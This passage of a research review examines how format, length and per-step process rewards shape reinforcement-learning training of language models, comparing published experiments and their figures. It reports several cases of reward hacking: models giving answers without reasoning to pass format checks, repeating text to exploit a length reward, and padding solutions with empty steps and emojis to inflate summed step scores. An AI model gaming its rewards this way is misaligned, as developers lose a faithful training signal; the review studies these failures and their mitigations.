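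Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 8,523 competition problems. With the format rewards, the model was still improving after 2,000 steps and reached 80.4% on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.4% for ordinary GRPO. When they kept the 13 templates but rewarded only correct answers, accuracy was consistently lower and collapsed at about 1,500 steps. They read the responses and found that the model had largely ignored the templates and written everything in one free style.

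The trained model was about equally accurate under every template tested, so no particular layout seems to explain the benefit. The format rewards probably helped by making the model follow varied instructions, which produced more varied responses to compare during training.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Task | Cost of a format error | Effect of the format reward |
|---|---|---|---|
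| Fan and colleagues | Questions answered from memory | 0.1 | Higher scores, shorter responses |
| Zhou and colleagues | Pairs of questions with real searches | 1 point and the turn | Faster start, lower final score |
| Lu and colleagues | Mathematics under 13 templates | Up to 1 point | Higher scores, later collapse |

The size of the penalty may be part of the explanation, since MEM1's penalty is as large as its reward for a correct answer and ten times the size of SSRL's. But size can't be the whole explanation, because PrAg-PO's format reward has the same range as its accuracy reward, from 0 to 1.

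How a model can avoid format errors probably matters more. A model solving a mathematics problem writes one response, and putting tags around the working doesn't make the problem harder. The MEM1 agent risks a format error on every turn, so it can make fewer errors by searching less.

Suppose the agent makes a format error on 10% of its turns and an error ends the attempt. If it takes two turns, it finishes without an error 81% of the time and earns 0.4 on average when it does. If it takes four turns, it finishes without an error 66% of the time, but earns 0.7 on average when it does because it has found more information.

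| Length of attempt | Average reward, errors earn 0 | Average reward, errors earn −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two turns | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Four turns | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The longer attempt is clearly better without the penalty but slightly worse with it. If the error rate fell to 5%, four turns would be better again even with the penalty, but by then the agent might have almost stopped making long attempts, so training would have few to reinforce.

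Zhou and colleagues saw something similar in the agent without the penalty. At the start of training, only about 55% of its actions were valid. Around step 150, the number of searches dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, which they interpret as a shortcut, perhaps to avoid format errors. After step 200, the agent searched more again, and its reward rose faster. The penalised agent may never have got past the shortcut. This is a guess, but it would fit with that agent's shorter contexts and with Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis that the format reward restricted exploration.

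The tasks also differ in how much a model loses by writing less. The format reward was associated with shorter responses in both SSRL and MEM1. Writing less probably does little harm when a model answers questions from memory. Fan and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off and found that, for the same number of tokens, longer thinking didn't improve the answers. The MEM1 agent, however, loses any fact that it leaves out of its summary.

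The effect of a format bonus also depends on the training algorithm. SSRL and PrAg-PO used GRPO, which can enlarge a small bonus when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, while MEM1 used PPO. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling runs, the model used the correct format in 76% of its responses with that division and in 0% without it. A model trained with another algorithm might likewise learn very little from a bonus as small as the 0.1 in SSRL.

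These explanations overlap, and the three experiments can't separate them. Separating them would take two series of runs on one task, one varying only the size of the penalty and the other varying only the strictness of the check.

### A format reward compared with a random one

These three experiments also rewarded correct answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested a format reward by itself. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with several weaker ones. Their format reward gave 1 to any response with something inside the box meant for the final answer, whether or not it was right. Their random reward gave 1 to half of all responses by chance. They also rewarded the model for matching answers known to be wrong.

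| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| A filled answer box | 13.8 |

The model started at 49.4%. The format reward raised its score by 13.8 points, but the random reward, which carried no information about the responses, raised it more. If Shao and colleagues had tested only the format reward, the gain would have looked like good evidence that rewarding a boxed answer improves reasoning.

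Shao and colleagues argue that training made the model use a method it already had. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses worked through the problem in Python code, although the model couldn't run the code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with any of the weaker rewards, around 90% or more of its responses used code. They also increased the use of code by prompting for it and by rewarding it directly, and accuracy rose each time.

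The switch to code probably explains only part of the gain. If responses with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share that used code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points. Even if every response had used code, accuracy would have risen by only 11.5 points, about half the gain from the random reward. The model must also have become more accurate within one or both groups, perhaps because it finished more answers in a form that the grader could read. Shao and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open.

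They then repeated the experiment with eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Each of the weaker rewards failed to produce similar gains in at least one other model, and some models got worse.

Training can teach a model an ability it lacked, or elicit one it already had by making the model use it more often. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so whatever Qwen2.5-Math gained from it was almost certainly elicited. Much of the gain from the format reward could have been elicited too. This would also explain why the result depends so much on the model family, since a reward can't elicit a useful habit that the model didn't acquire in its earlier training.

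Results on AIME, a harder competition, support the same conclusion. On the 2024 problems, rewarding format raised accuracy by 10.3 points and rewarding correct answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The weaker rewards may therefore have worked best on material that the models had seen before. However, AIME is a small test, with only 30 problems in the 2024 set, so each problem is worth 3.3 points.

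Of the three earlier comparisons, PrAg-PO's is the most vulnerable to this concern, because its test without format rewards used a Qwen2.5-Math model. SSRL's test used Llama models, which gain much less from arbitrary rewards. But both groups rewarded correct answers with and without the format reward, so neither result is purely a case of elicitation by an arbitrary reward.

### Strict and lenient accuracy

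A format reward can also raise a test score without changing how often the model works out the right answer. Suppose a test requires the final answer inside tags, and a model responds to 17 × 24 with "The answer is 408." A strict grader that checks only inside the tags marks the response wrong, while a lenient grader accepts 408 wherever it appears.

Suppose the model can solve 30 problems out of 100 but uses the tags on only 5 of those. Its strict accuracy is 5% and its lenient accuracy is 30%. If training teaches it no mathematics but gets it to use the tags on 20 of the 30, its strict accuracy rises to 20% and its lenient accuracy stays at 30%. Someone who saw only the strict score could mistake this for a fourfold improvement in mathematics.

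Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured strict and lenient accuracy using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Over a short GRPO run, strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, and the share of responses with the required tags rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. Lenient accuracy changed much less. They conclude that a large part of the early improvement came from putting answers the model could already work out into a form the grader could read.

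Du and colleagues also looked for the change inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on activity from the original model and all its later checkpoints together, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout training. The features that grew stronger responded mainly to arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas, and breaks between paragraphs or steps. Those that weakened responded more to the content of the problem, such as its objects and units. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

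To test whether these features caused the improvement, the researchers strengthened them in the original model, without reinforcement learning. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's, and the share of responses with tags rose to 60.0%. Lenient accuracy again changed only modestly. Random changes to the model's activity didn't produce the same peak. This is good evidence that the features control the format, but weaker evidence that training changed little else, because the main analysis covered a layer close to the model's output, where one would expect decisions about layout to show up.

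Progress seemed to have stopped, but when Du and colleagues restarted from that point and trained for 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy also reached 40.8%, so by then the model was putting all its correct answers in the tags. All of these percentages would fit a test of 120 problems, which would make the lenient gain 13 problems. The model seems to have got better at reaching right answers, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it learned the format.

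A model that gets more answers right after training may still be using abilities it had before. To test this, Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. They had the original model try each problem 64 times. It solved all 29 at least once, and on average 23.5% of its attempts were correct. Some of those attempts may have reached the right number through bad reasoning, but the result still suggests that training mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

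SSRL's scores require an exact match with the reference answer, so part of the benefit of its format reward may have come from answers that were easier to extract. Easier extraction may also explain part of the 13.8 points from rewarding a filled box. It can't explain the result in MEM1, where the agent with more training in the format got the lower strict score.

### Passing the check without reasoning

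Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained models to answer medical questions and describe two ways in which models exploited the reward. Some gave the final answer with no reasoning before it. Others used non-standard layouts that earned the reward without following the intended structure. Tarek and Beheshti's composite reward combines the reward for the answer with a penalty for each exploit. They report better-formatted reasoning and less reward hacking than in their baselines, with good accuracy.

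Such penalties work against the tricks the designer has noticed. They don't show that the reasoning in the approved layout contributes anything to the answer. An example from Fan and colleagues shows how little it can contribute. A trained Qwen2.5-7B model, asked when Philadelphia last won the Super Bowl, makes up a search result that gives the year as 2017. It then searches twice more for the same fact. One of the results it invents states that the team has not won since 1980 but that its last win was in 2017. The model answers 2017 without addressing the contradiction. A program that checks the order of the tags and whether they are empty can't detect the contradiction.

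The rules for self-checking in PrAg-PO have a similar gap. Under a template for verifying solutions, the model gets a quarter of a point for opening the checking section with "Let's verify step by step", whether it then checks the arithmetic or simply repeats it. Lu and colleagues left the self-checking templates out when they trained a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, because the templates slightly lowered its accuracy during training. Its solutions already included frequent self-doubt, which the templates could make excessive.

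An obvious way to prevent empty reasoning is to give the format reward only if the working contains at least, say, 50 words. This is stricter than SSRL's rule that the reasoning tags mustn't be empty. But a model asked for 17 × 24 can still arrive at 408 immediately and write 50 words of filler before giving it. The minimum also penalises good working that is short, such as 340 + 68 = 408, which is all this problem needs. Raising the minimum requires more filler and penalises more good working.

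### Small models, short runs and few seeds

The models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, and several have 1.5 billion. Larger models usually follow formatting instructions more reliably before any reinforcement learning, so they have less to learn from a format reward. They may also be better at finding loopholes. The effects could therefore be smaller or larger in the models that companies release.

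Which reward rule appears to work better can depend on how long training runs. In MEM1, the format penalty was ahead early in training but behind at the end, so a researcher who stopped early would have recommended the penalty. In PrAg-PO, training without format rewards collapsed at about 1,500 steps, five times the length of the runs in *Spurious Rewards*.

Few of the results include a measure of how much they would vary if someone repeated the training. Zhou and colleagues give a single score for each version of their reward. Lu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.3 points for their best MATH-500 result, but they got it by testing one trained model five times with the same random seed. This measures the noise in running the model, and a second training run could differ by much more. They also tested the model at intervals during training and reported the best checkpoints, which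 tends to make a method that trains for longer look better.

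## Experiments that reward longer or shorter working

Designers have rewarded models both for writing more and for writing less. Longer working lets a model check a step, notice a mistake and try another method, which can help on hard problems. Shorter working takes less compute, because the model runs once for every token it writes.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues found some evidence that longer working helps in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate correct solutions written by other models. It scored above 70% on MATH-500 after training on long solutions, but below 55% after training on short ones. The long and short solutions came from different models, though, so length may not explain the whole gap.

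They also found that working can grow too long without any length reward. They took two models that already wrote long solutions and trained them with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no other reward. Both models' responses grew longer until many hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Accuracy then fell, at its lowest to nearly zero.

### The cosine length reward

Yeo and colleagues designed their cosine reward to control length without making the model stop early on hard problems. A correct answer always scores more than a wrong one, shorter correct answers score more than longer ones, and longer wrong answers score more than shorter ones. The last rule is meant to encourage the model to keep thinking when it is unlikely to be right.

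For a response of $L$ tokens, the reward is

$$R(L) = r_{\text{long}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{\text{short}} - r_{\text{long}})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length, $r_{\text{short}}$ is the reward at length zero and $r_{\text{long}}$ is the reward as the length approaches the maximum. In the main runs, the reward for a correct answer falls from 2 to 1 as the response gets longer, and the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0. A response that hits the limit gets −10.

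| Length as a share of the limit | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| One half | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| Three quarters | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Limit reached | −10 | −10 |

With this rule, length and training accuracy were much more stable than with the plain reward, and the model did better on the tests. The penalty for hitting the limit probably explains much of the stability, because under the plain reward an unfinished response scored no worse than any other wrong answer.

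The rewards in the table also let a model score higher by adding useless text. Going from a quarter of the limit to three quarters lowers the reward for a correct answer by 0.7 points but raises the reward for a wrong answer by 7.1. Suppose a model is right half the time, however much it writes. Its average reward rises from −3.34 at a quarter of the limit to −0.16 at three quarters. Adding useless text over this range raises the average reward on any problem that the model solves less than ten elevenths of the time (about 91%).

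Yeo and colleagues found that, with enough training, the model exploited this by repeating itself to lengthen its responses to hard questions. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which they took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The repetition was worse when training accuracy was low, as expected from the arithmetic.

They added a repetition penalty. When a 40-token sequence appears again, each token in the repeated passage gets −0.05. Repeating 200 tokens therefore loses 10 points, the most a wrong answer could gain from length. The penalty applies to the repeated tokens rather than the whole response, so the model gets specific feedback about what to avoid. Responses became shorter and test scores rose. However, the check catches only exact repetition, so a model could evade it by rephrasing.

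Small changes to the settings had large effects. When Yeo and colleagues made the reward for a correct answer rise from 0 to 10 with length, responses grew very rapidly and test scores suffered because the model often failed to stop in time. Responses also grew when they lowered the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones. They interpret this as a kind of risk aversion, since a model that is penalized heavily for wrong answers needs to be more confident before it answers.

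*Gazal-R1* (2025) used the cosine reward to train a model for medical reasoning. The model's responses gradually became longer, which the paper interprets as more thorough reasoning. But the cosine reward gives longer wrong answers a higher score whether or not the extra text is useful, so the increase in length is weak evidence of thoroughness.

### The length term in Kimi k1.5

The Chinese company Moonshot AI had a different concern when it trained its reasoning model *Kimi k1.5* (2025). Responses grew much longer during training and the model's performance improved, but long responses were expensive and people often didn't like them. Moonshot therefore added a term that compares each response with the others to the same problem:

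$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\text{shortest}}}{L_{\text{longest}} - L_{\text{shortest}}}$$

A correct response gets $\lambda_i$, and a wrong one gets $\lambda_i$ or 0, whichever is lower. If every response has the same length, the term is 0 for all of them. Moonshot multiplies the term by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness.

Suppose the responses to a problem range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A correct response gets 0.5 at 1,000 tokens, 0 at 3,000 and −0.5 at 5,000. A wrong response gets 0 at any length up to 3,000 tokens and loses up to 0.5 beyond that. With a weight of 1, even the longest correct response earns 0.5 in total, which is more than any wrong response can earn, since those get at most 0.

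Because the comparison is relative, the absolute size of the differences in length doesn't affect the scores. If the shortest response is 1,000 tokens and the longest is 1,010, they still score 0.5 and −0.5. The model therefore keeps being rewarded for responses shorter than its other attempts, however short they all become.

On problems that the model always gets wrong, the cosine reward encourages longer responses, which makes sense if the model needs more time to find the answer, while Moonshot's term discourages them, which makes sense if the extra text is wasted. In early experiments, Moonshot found that the length penalty could slow learning at the start, so it first trained the model without the penalty and added it later.

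### A target of 4,000 tokens

Liu and colleagues tested a simpler rule in experiments on GDPO, their alternative to GRPO that normalises each reward separately. A response earned 1 point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They trained three models on 40,000 competition problems for 500 steps, including 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

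The length target was much easier to meet than the correctness target. The 1.5B model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered and kept improving under GDPO. It recovered less under GRPO and began to fall again after about 400 steps, while the longest responses became much longer.

The 7B model already wrote more than 4,000 tokens in most of its responses to AIME, the hardest test. Liu and colleagues trained it with the plain length reward and with a gated version that rewarded length only when the answer was correct.

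| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gated reward gives no credit for a short wrong answer, so training favors longer responses on problems where the model needs the space. This would explain why accuracy and the share of long responses both rose under gating.

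Liu and colleagues also tried to protect accuracy by giving the plain length reward less weight. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME responses by less than a percentage point under either algorithm, and the share clearly increased only at 0.25. With the gated reward, the share rose steadily as they lowered the weight.

The arithmetic of gating may explain this. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time with long working and 25% with short working, the plain reward favours short working at all four weights tested (1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25). The gated reward favours short working only at weights above 0.6, so lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 makes it favour long working instead.

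Liu and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each AIME problem, but the 2.3-point gain under gated GDPO is still weak evidence that the model improved on the original, because it is smaller than one problem's share of the score. The 5.2-point drop under plain GRPO is more convincing because the other two models also did worse. The 1.5B model fell from 29.8% to 23.1%, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 63.7% to 54.6%.

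The comparison with the untrained models doesn't isolate the effect of the length reward, because training also cut responses off at 8,000 tokens, which penalises long working even without a length reward. A run with the same limit that rewarded only correctness would show how much of the change came from the length reward and how much from the limit.

The 7B model lost little or no accuracy on easier tests. Under plain GRPO, the share of its MATH responses that were over-long fell from 26.0% to 0.5%, while accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1%. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the over-long share fell from 41.8% to 0.2% and accuracy rose from 49.8% to 53.2%. Much of what the model originally wrote on these problems was evidently unnecessary.

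### Training without correct answers

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* goes further and removes the reward for correctness altogether. A response earns 1 if its mathematics is properly formatted, plus a length reward that depends on $x$, its length as a fraction of the maximum:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & x \le p \\[2ex] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & x > p \end{cases}$$

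The reward peaks at $x = p$, where $p$ is normally 0.5. At that setting, a response a quarter of the maximum length gets 0.75, one at half gets 1, and one at the maximum gets −1. A badly formatted response can't earn more than 0 in total.

The researchers trained six models with this rule and compared them with models trained on correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another competition.

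| Model | Before training | Rewarded for format | Rewarded for format and length | Rewarded for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 32.9 |

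Rewarding format and length matched or beat rewarding correct answers on three of the six models. The paper reports that the other three reached 92% to 97% of the accuracy they obtained when correct answers were rewarded, but those figures include the accuracy the models had before training. Counting only the improvement from training, rewarding format and length produced 78% of the gain from rewarding correct answers for the 72B model, 85% for the Llama model and 88% for Mathstral.

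Some of the leads are fragile. When the researchers trained the 7B model on a different set of problems, the version rewarded for format and length scored an average of 3.6 points higher than the version rewarded for correct answers. But the two tied on MATH-500, and the version rewarded for correct answers did better on AMC. The whole lead came from AIME, where the difference was 13.3 points, or four problems.

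The effect of the length reward also varied. For the 7B model, adding it to the format reward raised the average score by 5.2 points. Replacing its smooth curve with straight lines that had the same peak and endpoints lowered the average to 51.0, slightly below the format reward alone. Other runs with the smooth curve scored between 55.0 and 57.4, so either the gain depends on the exact shape of the curve or scores vary between runs by more than that range.

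Moving the peak between 0.4 and 0.8 made little difference. With the peak at 0.1, however, responses kept shrinking and accuracy eventually fell. The researchers also tried a rule from earlier work that adds $L/L_{\max}$ to the reward for correctness, so the reward always rises with length. By step 54, 52.9% of responses had hit the length limit, and accuracy dropped badly.

### Whether length stood in for correctness

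A reward for format and length could improve accuracy in two ways. Among several responses to one problem, those closest to the target length might be correct more often, so rewarding length would indirectly reward correctness. Or the reward might bring out a habit the model already had, such as finishing its solutions or checking them.

Length must have been partly a proxy for correctness. A response that reaches the length limit usually has no final answer, so a rule that penalises very long responses also penalises many wrong ones. This connection weakens once most responses finish within the limit. If the problem were 17 × 24, a neatly formatted response of medium length that answered 398 would outscore a very short one that correctly answered 408.

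The evidence for elicitation is stronger. Before training, the 7B model could solve 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 64 attempts. This rose to 94.4% after training on format and length, the same as after training on correct answers. Training made the model much more reliable on a single attempt but hardly changed which problems it could solve. On AIME, the share solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 63.3% to 66.7% with format and length and to 73.3% with correct answers. Training on correct answers may therefore have taught the model something more, though the difference is only two problems.

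Although the 7B model was trained only on mathematical problems, its accuracy at predicting the output of short programs also rose, from 27.5% to 57.6%. The rule contained no information about programs, so it probably brought out an existing ability or made the model's answers easier to extract.

These results fit the earlier experiments in which even random rewards improved a Qwen2.5-Math model. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* tested one suggested explanation for those gains, that GRPO's clipping strengthens habits the model already has, and the 7B model still scored 55.0 with clipping turned off. On three sets of problems the model had probably not seen, its average accuracy rose from 5.2% to 18.8%, compared with 16.3% after training on correct answers. Memorised test problems are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the model may still have been using methods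 it had learned from similar problems. The paper predicts little benefit for models without strong existing ability.

### Cutting useful steps or padding

Accuracy on whole tests gives only indirect evidence about which text a length penalty removes, and reports conflict even on accuracy. *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* reports much shorter responses in four settings with the same or better performance. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) argues that simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often makes models worse, partly because the penalty doesn't match the problem's difficulty. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that both can be right, since the same length target lowered their 7B model's accuracy on AIME but not on MATH.

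The most direct evidence from 2026 comes from outside mathematics. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that reasons about what a user may want and then recommends a search query. The report points out that a response may be short because the user's intent was obvious or because the model guessed a popular query without looking at the user's information. A long response may be redundant or contain a necessary inference that connects different kinds of products.

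When the developers applied a fixed length penalty, the model went through a stage of predicting queries directly, with little visible reasoning. As training continued, the penalty cut the reasoning faster than the model could learn to keep its queries tied to the user's information. The penalty may have cut mostly dispensable text at first, but it eventually cut reasoning that the model needed. The developers concluded that a length reward should depend on the quality of the query. A penalty may become harmful at a very different point in mathematics, since solving equations is very different from recommending queries.

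Other researchers have tried to direct the penalty at unnecessary steps. *APR* (2026) argues that penalties on the whole response can't tell redundant passages from necessary ones and so risk removing both. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets the target at the median length of the correct responses to each problem, so harder problems get more room. Responses within the target get no penalty. For longer ones, the total penalty is

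$$P = \lambda\,\frac{L-L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}$$

and most of it falls on the steps that contributed least to progress. If the target is 1,000 tokens, a response of 1,500 tokens gets a penalty of 0.5λ, and a line that corrects an earlier mistake should bear less of it than a line that restates the question. This works only as well as the method can measure a step's contribution, and some useful steps are hard to recognise. A check that finds no mistake, for instance, changes nothing in the solution.

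### Longer working and better reasoning

Length can change during training for reasons unrelated to how a model reasons, such as GRPO's division by response length. In another of Yeo and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses got shorter during training and then grew again, but never beyond their starting length. They grew as the model moved back towards its original behaviour, which suggests that the penalty for diverging from the reference model caused the growth. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but the model didn't use words such as "recheck" or "alternatively" noticeably more often.

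Counting reflective words such as "alternatively" doesn't reliably show whether a model is reasoning well. When Yeo and colleagues reduced the credit that early steps received for a correct answer, the model wrote "alternatively" more often but abandoned promising approaches too quickly. It scored 47.9% on MATH-500, below the 50.4% it had scored before reinforcement learning. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* found that its length reward increased both accuracy and the use of reflective words, but some responses kept switching methods without solving the problem, sometimes while repeating phrases.

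Length and accuracy together don't measure the quality of a model's reasoning. Suppose a length penalty halves a model's working and its accuracy stays at 70%. The model may have stopped writing text it didn't need, or it may still carry out the missing steps internally. Length and accuracy would be the same in both cases, but in the second, a reader couldn't check the unwritten steps.

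## Experiments that score each step of the working

A process reward gives each step of the working its own score, unlike a length reward, which treats every line alike. The step scores usually come from a process reward model, a second language model that takes the problem and the working so far as input and outputs a number for the latest step.

### How a process reward model learns to score

To train such a scorer, a developer needs solutions divided into labeled steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked each step of many solutions as correct or not. They replaced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a score. They trained the new layer first, then the whole network at a learning rate 100 times lower.

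If the label $y$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and the scorer outputs a probability $s$ that the step is correct, training usually reduces the loss

$$-\big[\,y\log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,\big]$$

Giving 0.9 to an incorrect step costs 2.30, while giving it 0.1 costs only 0.11.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, labelled steps using sampled continuations instead of human judgments. Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote eight continuations from each step, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer. This test is lenient: if the model recovers from a mistake in 10% of its continuations, the mistake has a 57% chance of counting as correct. A line such as "Let me think about this" hardly changes the model's chance of reaching the right answer, so it will also count as correct on any problem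 the model can usually solve.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes labels that record whether a step is correct from labels that estimate how likely it is to lead to the right answer. Neither kind penalises padding, because a true but needless statement is still correct and barely changes the chance of a right answer.

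The early case for process rewards came from mathematics. Uesato and colleagues studied feedback on steps and feedback on answers in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K for *Let's Verify Step by Step* in 2023. Much of the later evidence came from using a scorer to choose among finished answers. A model writes many solutions to a problem, the scorer rates each step, and a program picks the solution whose worst step scores highest. Cheng and colleagues tested their scorer in nearly this way, on 1,024 answers to each MATH problem from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A single answer was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the scorer's choice 62.6%.

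### Choosing answers and training on the scores

A scorer that is good at choosing answers may still be a bad source of rewards. Suppose it wrongly gives top marks to an odd kind of response that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts. This response would appear among 8 answers on fewer than 1% of problems, and among 1,024 answers on 64%. The scorer's error can therefore affect which answer is chosen, but choosing doesn't change the model, so the response stays rare. In training, every high score makes the response more likely, until the model may write little else.

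This is consistent with the survey, which reports that process reward models are often better than methods that score whole solutions at choosing answers to multi-step problems. It also reports that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and that they can lead to severe reward hacking.

### Needless steps under summed scores

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with PPO. A correct answer earned 5 points, and each step added a score between 0 and 1. Without step scores, training raised the model's accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. With them, accuracy had fallen to 11.2% after one pass through the data, and responses had become much longer, with many more steps.

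In one problem, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, then "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97, and continued this way without doing any mathematics. Later steps shrank to single words and an emoji. These scored low, with 0.13 for the step "nothing" and 0.20 for the emoji. But any positive score raises the total, and this response received 146.42 points, about 29 times the reward for a correct answer.

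The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution by adding lines such as "Step done.", repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the final sentence. With a fixed penalty for each step, the padded version could still score higher in all three cases. Dividing the total by the number of steps failed when the final sentence was repeated often enough, presumably because a high-scoring sentence raises the average. When they normalised the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* had done, the model reached 29.7% after two passes through the data but only 12.4% after five.

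### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues then changed the scores so that extra steps couldn't raise the total without limit. If $s_k$ is the scorer's output for step $k$, their Clip rule replaces it with

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. A step above the threshold earns nothing and a step below it loses points.

Their Delta rule subtracts the next step's score from each step's own. For a solution with $K$ steps,

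$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ s_k & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step gets no process reward because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. The table shows both rules applied to a solution with one bad step, using a threshold of 0.7.

| Step | Score | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
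| 3 (the mistake) | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.9 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

PPO credits a step with all the rewards from that point on. Under Delta, these add up to the step's own score, which is 0.8 for step 2 and 0.3 for step 3. The mistake in step 3 therefore gets less credit than step 2, even though step 2 earns the largest Delta reward for coming just before it. With raw scores, step 1 would get credit for all 2.9 points, so any step that led to more steps would look good.

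Under neither rule can a model raise its total reward by padding its working with extra steps. Under Clip, extra steps either lower the total or leave it unchanged, so training may lead a model to write too few. Under Delta, the process rewards always add up to the first step's score, which can't exceed 1. Because the model writes that first step, Delta doesn't guarantee, as potential-based shaping does, that the best policy stays the same.

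| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| With a score for the whole solution | 30.57% |
| With raw step scores, after one pass | 11.16% |
| With Clip | 30.30% |
| With Delta | 30.68% |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44% |

The two rules together clearly prevented the collapse, but whether they made step scores worthwhile is less clear. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding step scores with both rules raised accuracy on MATH by an average of 0.4 percentage points over training on correct answers alone, and one model got slightly worse. The average gain was 1.2 points when the models sampled their tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts barely changed, rising for four models, staying level for one and falling for another. The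 step scores therefore seem to have made the models a little more reliable on problems they could already solve.

### The sum and the minimum

Cheng and colleagues also blamed the practice of adding up step scores. When people use step scores to choose an answer, they usually judge a solution by its lowest score, but standard reinforcement learning uses the sum. Cheng and colleagues' scores can be negative, so suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.6, 0.5 and −0.4. The sum is 0.7. If the model inserts five empty steps that score 0.3 each, the sum rises to 2.2, but the minimum stays at −0.4 because the mistake is still there.

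Summing the scores also gives credit to the wrong steps. One response in their training data had three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them incorrect. Before any baseline was subtracted, the planning steps got credit of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, because each step's credit included every later score. All six solution steps got negative credit, including one that the scorer had rated 0.90. An update on this response would teach the model to plan more and solve less.

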